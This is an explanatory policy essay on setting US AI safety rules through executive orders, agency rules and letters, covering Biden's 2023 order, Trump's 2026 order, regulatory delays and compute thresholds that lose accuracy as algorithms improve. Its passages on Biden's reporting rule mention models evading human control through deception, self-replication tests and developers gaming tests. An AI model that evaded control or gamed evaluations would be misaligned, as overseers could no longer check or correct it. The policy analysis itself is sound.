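# Setting AI safety rules by executive action while AI capabilities change quickly

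## What a president can order, and how quickly AI changes

In the United States, the president and federal agencies can set safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. The president can sign an executive order, an agency can publish a regulation or guidance, and an official can write to a single company. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both applied these powers to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Biden signed a broad order in October 2023, and Trump signed a much narrower one in June 2026. Speed is much of the attraction, because AI capabilities now change within months. But the faster measures usually have less legal force than a statute or apply to fewer companies, and models keep improving even during the weeks that a fast measure takes.

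### Executive orders and the law behind them

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute generally defines the term. But lawyers accept that presidents have the power to issue these orders, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide.

Federal officials have to follow an executive order, but it affects private citizens only indirectly, as the politics site Good Authority points out. An order on its own changes how officials treat an AI company. They may ask it for information, change what the government buys, or begin work on a regulation. To compel the company to do something, the president needs power from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the presidency's own powers, or from a statute in which Congress has delegated some of its own power. Orders that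 rest on Article II often concern the armed forces or foreign relations, so in practice a president who wants to compel a domestic software business has to rely on a statute.

In 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the order in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the leading case on what a president can order, because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which held that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Truman's seizure failed because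 Congress had already set out other ways to take over plants and he had used none of them. An order requiring AI developers to hold a licence, with no statute behind it, would probably do badly in court too. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, avoids the question by stating that its section on frontier models may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

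Presidents face a similar limit when they use money as leverage. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court held the order unconstitutional because the power to spend belongs to Congress, and Congress had not allowed the president to attach such a condition.

Orders go through a loose process. Under a procedure that President John F. Kennedy laid down in 1962, a draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, which then sends it to the agencies with an interest. According to Richards, an order commonly goes through at least three drafts and three rounds of comments before Justice Department lawyers check the text and the president signs it. A president who skips these steps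 faces no legal penalty. The public has no right to comment at any stage, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make and defend their decisions, does not cover the president. The Act does cover the agencies that carry out an order, so opponents often sue over what those agencies do.

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes or revokes it. Revoking it takes one new order. Richards follows a workplace notice about union membership through four presidencies. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post it in April 1992, Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Clinton, the younger Bush and Obama each acted within about a month of taking office. Trump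 revoked Biden's AI order just as quickly, in January 2025. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet on the June order, still lists the removal of Biden's AI policies among Trump's achievements. A developer deciding whether to build a testing programme around an executive order therefore has to consider that a new president may revoke it after the next election.

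Officials have relied mainly on two statutes to compel AI companies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can fund production and, when national defence requires it, make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers of very large models report to the government. Under export-control law, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require companies to get a licence before sending specified goods, software or technology abroad.

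Congress wrote neither of these as an AI safety law, so they fit that purpose imperfectly. Before using the Defense Production Act to control how a material reaches the civilian market, for example, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. In April 2020 Trump made that finding for meat and poultry, to keep processing plants open during the pandemic, so the test is not hard to meet. But it is about scarcity, and a government worried about an AI model usually fears that too many people will get hold of it. The act's reach may also shrink, because a bill to renew it would limit the contract powers to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

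### The agencies involved

In AI policy, the Commerce Department administers most export controls and houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and mission in a department statement on "transforming" the institute. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found it somewhat contradictory that CAISI should uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. CAISI's practical work changed less than the new name might suggest. NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and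 joint research on commercial AI systems.

Much of the authority over the most capable models now lies outside the Department of Commerce. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, belongs to the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Trump's June 2026 order has the NSA director decide, in consultation with CISA's director, which models pose enough of a cyber danger to need special handling. Commerce, acting through NIST, has a consulting role in the wider programme, and the order does not name CAISI.

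### From statute to letter

A statute is the strongest instrument and usually the slowest, though its timing depends heavily on whether Congress faces a deadline. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A House committee approved a bill to renew and revise the act by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. A stopgap spending bill moved faster. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had a text ready on August 2, with a section to extend the act. The Senate passed the stopgap on August 8, the House followed on September 1, and it became law the next day, as GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October Trump was using the act again, this time to raise oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump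 Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. Congress can therefore legislate in a month when the alternative is a government shutdown and the text mostly extends existing law, but a bill that changes the substance can stall for months even with unanimous committee support.

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a binding rule. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 16 such rules in 2009 and found, from limited records, that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. In 2016 Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, studied "economically significant" rules, the costly ones that need a cost-benefit analysis. These took 2.4 years on average, the magazine Safety+Health reported, but those finished in 2016 took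 3.8. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives an average of 4.4 years for rules where the agency first published an advance notice to ask for ideas. Michael Tanglis, the study's lead author, warned that a president might soon be unable to complete an economically significant rule within one term.

These numbers deserve some scepticism. Sixteen case studies are a small sample, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has objected that people who call the regulatory process broken tend to argue from anecdotes. Agencies also publish more than 2,000 final rules a year on average (GAO 2026), so rulemaking as a whole is hardly stalled. But most of those rules are routine. A binding safety rule for frontier models would be new, technical and expensive to comply with, and its opponents would have money for lawyers, so I would be surprised if it were finished near the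 fast end of the range.

An agency can act faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered any public comments. The agency usually needs "good cause" to do this, such as an urgent crisis. Agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules that GAO reviewed, and their use of the exception peaked during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. An interim final rule saves only the time spent on consultation, because officials still have to draft and clear it. A major rule also normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, so that Congress can review it, but GAO found in 2026 that agencies did not always wait the full 60 days.

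Guidance explains how an agency reads the law or what it recommends. Agencies can produce it in weeks because it does not have the force of law. In the June 2026 order, Trump gave CISA 30 days to release guidance on defending government systems, along with directives that bind other agencies. The deadline suggests what the White House considered feasible, though it doesn't show how long the work took.

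An executive order can take effect as soon as the president signs it, but it often directs agencies to write the details, so the full policy isn't in place until they finish. The quickest way to bind a company is an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a specified export now needs a licence. The company must comply from then on, with no public comment period beforehand. The department can act this quickly because Congress passed the export-control statute, and the department wrote the regulations under it, years earlier.

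### The pacing problem

AI development has been fast even compared with the shorter of these periods. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave real freelance projects to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a rate about sixteen times as high, 41.3%, for its newest public model in its results for *Claude Fable 5.2*.

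The rise was uneven. Three other recent models in Anthropic's table score between 17.9% and 21.3% on the same index, so the newest model's score is roughly double the next best. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, the newest model scores 74.2%, only 6.5 percentage points above the closest of those three. An official who had watched only the exam would have had little warning of the jump in paid work. The index measures economic usefulness and is only an indirect guide to how dangerous a model might be.

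Suppose that officials had begun work on a rule in October 2025, when the best score was 2.5%. The durations above give these finishing dates:

| Instrument | Time taken | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Economically significant rule with advance notice (Public Citizen average) | 4.4 years | Early 2030 |
| Notice-and-comment rule (GAO average) | About 4 years | Late 2029 |
| Economically significant rule (Public Citizen average) | 2.4 years | Early 2028 |
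| Fastest rule among GAO's 16 cases | About 1 year | Late 2026 |
| Stopgap statute of 2026, from committee text to signature | 1 month | November 2025 |
| Guidance, at the deadline in the June 2026 order | 30 days | November 2025 |

Even at the pace of the fastest of GAO's sixteen cases, drafters would have started when AI agents succeeded at one project in 40 and finished when agents succeeded at about two in five. At the average pace, they would still have nearly three years to go.

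Legal scholars call it the pacing problem when a technology changes faster than the rules for it. The term goes back at least to 2011, when it was the subtitle of Marchant and Allenby's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, was still using it when he told ASU News that technology was changing faster than governance (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). The Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, credits Larry Downes with the best statement of the idea. He wrote in a 2009 book that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

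Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, went further than Downes, arguing that technology is speeding up while the law is, if anything, slowing down, with legislation in gridlock, regulation becoming more rigid and courts moving very slowly. He expected some problems to fall under increasingly outdated rules and others to have no meaningful oversight. The 1950 production statute used on AI developers is arguably one such outdated rule.

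Marchant's own remedy for AI is "soft law", meaning standards, codes and guidance that nobody can enforce in court. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* he concedes that it is far from perfect but defends it as better than the alternatives. His argument is persuasive about speed, but a company can stop following a voluntary standard when compliance would put it at a disadvantage, for instance when a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

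How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends on what it contains. A duty to report a serious accident within a few days works about as well when AI systems score 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index as it did when they scored 2.5%. A rule that applies only to models above a fixed amount of computing power, or that relies on a particular list of tests, can become unsuited to the models it was meant for within a year.

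## The 2023 order that tried to cover all of AI

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the main attempt to deal with AI in a single presidential document. It takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Until then, the administration had mostly relied on persuasion. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and later that year more than a dozen companies promised to test their models and share safety information, according to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025). Biden's order continued much of this voluntary work and added a legal duty for a few companies.

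### An instruction, a deadline and a product

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out eight principles, which cover safety, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and relations with other countries. Its instructions are just as broad. Biden asked for a study of how AI could help someone make a biological weapon, ways to label AI-made images, visa appointments for AI experts, and advice on AI in transport.

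Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) went through the order line by line and found 150 separate requirements and more than 50 federal bodies with the main responsibility for at least one (*By the Numbers*, 2023). Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted "more than 100" actions, and so did GAO. The counts probably differ because some divided the longer paragraphs more finely than others. Stanford counted 21 requirements for hiring AI specialists into government, almost as many as the 23 on safety testing, critical infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction combined.

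A typical requirement gave a particular official a set number of days to produce something. The Treasury secretary, for example, had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage cybersecurity risks from AI. Other requirements depended on earlier ones. The secretary of homeland security had 180 days to work NIST's risk framework into the safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. White House officials then had another 240 days to get agencies to take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory. If everyone had used all the time allowed, that stage would have ended on December 23, 2024, four weeks before the next inauguration.

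About 72% of the requirements had a fixed deadline, and 94% of those deadlines fell within a year of the signing. That year ended a week before the November 2024 presidential election. Two weeks after the signing, Stanford HAI suggested that the White House may have set short deadlines to finish as much as possible within Biden's first term, because a new president might revoke the order.

### Company reporting

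The strongest demand on private companies was in section 4.2. Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. In practice, a compute threshold decided who had to report until Commerce set its own technical conditions.

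Developers had to report their training plans and how they protected the work from attack. They also had to disclose who held each model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for all of this, using a power to collect information for studies of the industries that supply national defence. That power needs no finding of scarcity. The Commerce Department argued in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that military suppliers would build these models into their equipment, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure. The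 advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* that the choice of statute was controversial. The department's argument seems reasonable for collecting information about security and reliability, but it would be much harder to use it to justify a rule about which models a company may release.

The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. But a survey covers only one point in time, and Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", so BIS decided to collect it through a regulation. It published a proposal on September 11, 2024, 317 days after Biden signed the order.

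Under the proposal, a company would have told BIS every quarter about any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies were over the thresholds and that the survey would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total (Federal Register (2024)). With 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, which is very little for firms that can afford such training runs.

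Business groups still objected to quarterly reporting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified it and asked for annual reports. Annual reports would have been cheaper, but a developer can plan, train and release a model in less than a year, so officials might have learned about some models only after their release.

Public comments closed on October 11, 2024, which left BIS 101 days before the change of president. It never published a final rule. To finish in time, it would have had to go from order to final rule in under 15 months, close to the fastest of the sixteen rulemakings GAO studied. Under Trump, the department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the proposal at the final-rule stage, as reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Such an entry doesn't commit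 a department to anything, and it may have been left over from the previous administration.

### NIST's testing guidelines

NIST had 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to write several documents on safe development and testing. According to Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker, NIST asked the public for information in December 2023 and held a workshop in January. On April 29, 2024, it released two drafts, one applying its risk framework to generative AI and the other on writing secure software for AI models. It published final versions of both, as nonbinding guidance, on the day they were due.

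The guidelines on testing the most capable models took longer. NIST's AI Safety Institute released a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024. It advises developers on how to foresee and measure the ways people might misuse a model. A second draft followed in January 2025, days before the inauguration, and the guidelines were still not final when the order ended.

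This mattered for company reporting as well, because Biden had tied the two together. Companies were supposed to report red-team results based on NIST's guidance, but the reporting began on day 90 and the guidance was not due until day 270. The order's drafters had seen the gap. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had done on a short list of dangers:

- making it easier to develop or use biological weapons
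- finding and exploiting software flaws
- using software to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication

Because the guidance was unfinished, this stopgap list was arguably still the working standard in January 2025. It named subjects for testing but no methods, and it covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so Commerce would have struggled to compare different developers' results.

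### The AI Safety Institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after the order was signed. The institute was a new unit within NIST that would help carry out the order, although the order never mentions it. Raimondo named its leaders on February 7, 2024 and launched a consortium of outside companies and organisations the next day. Stanford HAI's tracker cites the institute as a sign of progress on several of the order's requirements, including the benchmarks, the red-team guidelines and the company reports. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

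Raimondo had created the institute within her own department, so revoking the order did not close it. It still operates, under the name CAISI. Of the three projects described here, it was the only one Biden had not specifically ordered, and it has operated the longest.

### How many deadlines agencies met

The White House reported perfect results. At 90 days and again at 180 days, it announced that agencies had completed everything due by then. Stanford HAI looked for public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheets and could confirm only some of it, in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) and then in Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*:

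| Time since signing | Requirements due | Confirmed complete | In progress | No conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) | 8 (38%) | 2 (10%) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) | 11 (16%) | 9 (13%) |

The true completion rate at 180 days was probably between 71% and 100%. Agencies had good reasons to keep some of the work secret. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, did not publish its assessments of how AI might weaken critical infrastructure because they could have helped attackers. Other gaps in the public record are harder to excuse. The White House announced that the Department of Transportation had set up a new AI working group, but Stanford's researchers found no other evidence of it.

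Even the lower figure was good by past standards. In 2022, Stanford HAI examined two earlier AI orders and a 2020 statute and could verify less than 40% of their requirements. But these checks show only that an agency produced something, so a thin report counts as much as a useful one.

Evidence on the order's later months is weaker because Stanford stopped updating its status entries on June 18, 2024. GAO found that agencies had fully met 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The administration reported that by the end of 2024 agencies had met all their goals except a few with 2025 deadlines, according to a law firm's alert that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Nobody outside the government seems to have checked that claim requirement by requirement.

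By January 2025, agencies had apparently done nearly everything the order asked of them, but some of the most important work was unfinished. The order often asked an agency only to propose a rule or start a process. In January 2024, for example, Commerce met a deadline by proposing a rule that would require US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train very powerful models. The task counted as complete, but the proposal didn't require companies to report anything, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

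### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, as Aona's *US Executive Order 14110* records, and by its lettering is the 59th item on a list of Biden's actions. The agencies must have expected it, because the Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

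Revoking an order doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have already done under it. Three days after revoking the 2023 order, Trump therefore signed another, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, which told officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own policy. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reports that Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, expected some finished products to stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The proposed rules and the duty to submit safety test results stopped the day Trump revoked the 2023 order.

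NIST's finished documents had always been voluntary for companies, so they could remain useful without the order. The White House's guidance to agencies on their own use of AI also outlived the order, until the Trump administration replaced it later in 2025. The government kept its power under the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies, so Trump's Commerce Department could have sent out another survey at any time while the act was in force.

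Trump's June 2026 order revived some of these ideas. It restored government testing of frontier models, with a classified process to measure how good they are at cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Biden's definition of a dual-use model had already included models that could find and exploit software flaws automatically, but Trump made cyber capability the only criterion, leaving out biological weapons and the evasion of human control. Participation is voluntary, whereas Biden had used compulsion. Developers who take part give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Trump's order goes further than Biden's in having government officials test the models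 themselves, whereas Biden mostly asked companies for the results of their own tests.

### Technical change or a change of president

There is little evidence that Order 14110 failed because technology outran its rules. The clearest sign of ageing is its definition of a computing cluster, which covered machines in a single data centre linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. That definition would presumably have caught some fairly ordinary clusters and missed others spread over several sites. But BIS proposed a correction less than eleven months later, which would have raised the speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre requirement.

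The change of president did much more damage. It ended the company reports and stopped the unfinished rules, though nothing about AI models had made these measures useless by January 2025. BIS had written that the compute threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use", so the reporting system had hardly begun to take effect.

Slow administration was also a cause, and it made the change of president more damaging. If BIS had proposed its rule in the spring of 2024 and finished it by the autumn, Trump could still have revoked the order, but BIS would normally have had to go through notice and comment again to repeal the rule. Officials might have stopped enforcing it in the meantime, but a final rule would still have been harder to remove than a survey and a draft.

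The order might still have aged badly. It was in force for less than 15 months, and most of it called for reports and guidance within the first year. If Biden's party had kept the White House, the order's technical definitions would have faced a much harder test in 2025 and 2026.

### Was one order for everything a good idea?

The best argument for a broad order is that many AI risks don't fall within any one agency's remit. For example, an attacker might obtain a dangerous virus through a company that makes custom DNA. Biden told the White House science office to set standards for screening customers' orders, in consultation with eight other departments and officials. NIST had to work with industry on the technical details, and every agency that funds biology research had to require its grant holders to buy from suppliers that follow the standards. The Department of Homeland Security then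 had to test whether the screening worked. A president could order all of this in two pages, but none of these agencies could have arranged it alone.

A broad order also shows agencies that the president cares about the subject, which affects how they assign staff and money. Thirteen requirements applied to all federal agencies or to large unnamed groups of them. Because the list of deadlines was public, outsiders could embarrass an agency that did nothing. Earlier Stanford HAI research had found that agencies verifiably carry out tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them, and the results at 180 days fit that pattern.

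But the workload was heavy and uneven. The Commerce Department had 24 requirements, more than any other department. NIST had to write its guidance and set up a new institute in the same nine months. Across the government, 48 deadlines fell in the second 90 days. Stanford HAI noted that the government lacked the technical experts to carry out many of the tasks, which is why the order contained so many instructions about hiring. Agencies had to recruit specialists while already doing the work that required them. A shorter list might have let BIS issue its reporting rule sooner, although nothing in the public record proves that the other tasks caused the delay.

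The order's breadth also created political risk, because it put reporting on dangerous models in the same document as civil rights and labour policy. A president who disliked any of it had a reason to revoke all of it. Separate orders might have helped the safety provisions survive, but probably not by much, since the industry disliked the reporting duty itself and Trump revoked dozens of narrower orders on the same day.

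A more serious problem is that the parts of such an order go out of date at different speeds. An instruction to recruit engineers or protect model weights from theft can stand for years, while a technical definition may need changing within months. Biden's drafters knew this and told the secretary of commerce to update the technical conditions for reporting "as needed on a regular basis". But they set no deadline for the first update, although about 90% of the requirements in the safety section had one and this requirement depended most on the pace of AI development. BIS first proposed changes in September 2024, and they never took effect.

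## Deciding which models a rule applies to

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to keep updating the technical conditions that determined which companies had to report. Every rule for frontier models needs conditions like these, and they are often the first part of the rule to become outdated. They have to identify dangerous models by something officials can check, such as an amount of computing power or a test score. The chosen number is useful only while its relation to danger stays roughly the same, and better training methods keep changing that relation.

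A rule that uses a computing-power threshold may both cover a large but weak model that poses little risk and leave out a smaller one that is much more capable.

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, reviewed the options in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024). It discusses technical inputs, capabilities, what a developer knows about its model, and the setting in which people use the model. It also covers the legal obstacles an agency faces when it wants to revise a definition quickly. Most of the practical debate since then has concerned four triggers:

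| Trigger | Input | Output | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of operations used in training | Every model above a fixed number | Efficient training keeps capable models below the number |
| Tested capability | Scores on chosen tests | Every model that reaches a set score | Tests miss some dangers, and developers can game them |
| Official designation | An official's judgement of the evidence | The models that the official names | Decisions come late, or for political reasons |
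| Size or spending of the developer | Revenue, research budget or total computing power | A company and all its frontier models | Small companies with strong models escape |

### Training compute

Biden's order set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than general ones, so the 10^26 threshold would have excluded nearly all of them.

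A developer can work out before training starts whether the rule will apply, by multiplying the speed of its chips by the length of the run. The order's reporting threshold for a computing cluster was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need about twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed to reach 10^26 operations, and perhaps a month at realistic speeds. Officials can also impose duties during training, before there is a finished model to test. No other trigger based on individual models can be used so early.

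The trouble is that compute is only one of the things that make a model capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. Then they assumed a simple relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

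Here k is how much capability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in how much compute Meta used, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by about 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

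Biden signed his order 3.1 years before early December 2026. A sixfold gain each year compounds over that time to 6^3.1, or about 260. The capability that took 10^26 operations to reach in October 2023 would then take only about 4×10^23. The table also shows a slower rate and the ninefold rate that Ho and colleagues found when they looked only at the models with the best algorithms.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Total gain over 3.1 years | Compute for the same capability in December 2026 | Time until the threshold is ten times too high |
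|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 30× | 3×10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 260× | 4×10^23 | 15 months |
| 9× | 910× | 1×10^23 | 13 months |

On the central estimate, a developer could match the capability the order's drafters had in mind while using less than 0.5% of the threshold.

This calculation depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. It treats capability as a single number and extends a trend measured up to 2025 through the whole of 2026. The starting point is partly hypothetical, since hardly any model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The annual rate is very uncertain, because k differed considerably among the three Llama families. Ho and colleagues put the possible range at 1 to 50 times a year. At a rate of 1 the threshold hasn't drifted at all, while at 50 only 5×10^20 operations would now be enough, which is hard to believe.

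Two further assumptions could skew the calculation in opposite directions. First, it uses a constant rate, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by models that reason at length before answering. If better algorithms caused much of that acceleration, the drift has been faster than a constant rate implies. Second, the calculation assumes that a new algorithm helps small training runs as much as large ones. Many algorithms help large runs more, which Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates with made-up numbers. A technique might save a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A small run in 2026 may therefore need more compute than the table suggests.

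Even the threefold rate is a problem for an agency that has to go through notice and comment. Public Citizen found that an economically significant rule takes 2.4 years on average. A compute threshold that officials chose at the start would be about 14 times too high by the time the rule was finished at the threefold rate, and about 70 times too high at the sixfold rate.

### What Anthropic disclosed

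In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). These models showed the drift in practice, because Anthropic would not have had to report them based on training compute even if Biden's reporting rule had still been in force with its original threshold.

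Developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates for Claude were generally too high. An official who relied on public estimates would have believed the threshold was working better than it was. A compute rule therefore needs to require companies that say they are below the threshold to report their figures, or at least to undergo an audit.

The disclosure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted on the forum LessWrong, so Anthropic didn't get below 10^26 by leaving that out. But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models used more. The old threshold may still cover Anthropic's strongest models while missing slightly weaker ones.

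The same day, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOPs could miss quite capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He said that relying on that number alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, the same level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

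McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a company's usual advice about its own regulation. But dividing the threshold by ten offsets only 15 months of drift at the sixfold rate, or 25 months at the threefold rate. Officials would have to lower it again by about the end of a presidential term, and each cut would subject more models to the rule, including some harmless ones.

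Developers can also get below a compute threshold by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Training the small model may take little compute even though it inherits much of the large model's ability. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, but people drafting a rule can't exclude them as easily. They have to decide whether to add the large model's compute to the small model's total, and how to do that when another company trained the large model.

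### Perplexity as a possible replacement

Officials could measure the trained model itself rather than the inputs to its training. One possible measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

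In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts, and a lower number is better. To measure it, a tester takes text the model hasn't seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. If the model gives each correct token a 50% chance, its log-perplexity is 0.69 in natural logarithms and its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

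Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in prediction. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity, as OpenAI measures it, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Davidmanheim quotes the resulting proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit.

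A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy. They asked AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They proposed an agreement between companies, but a government could use the same measure in an order or a regulation.

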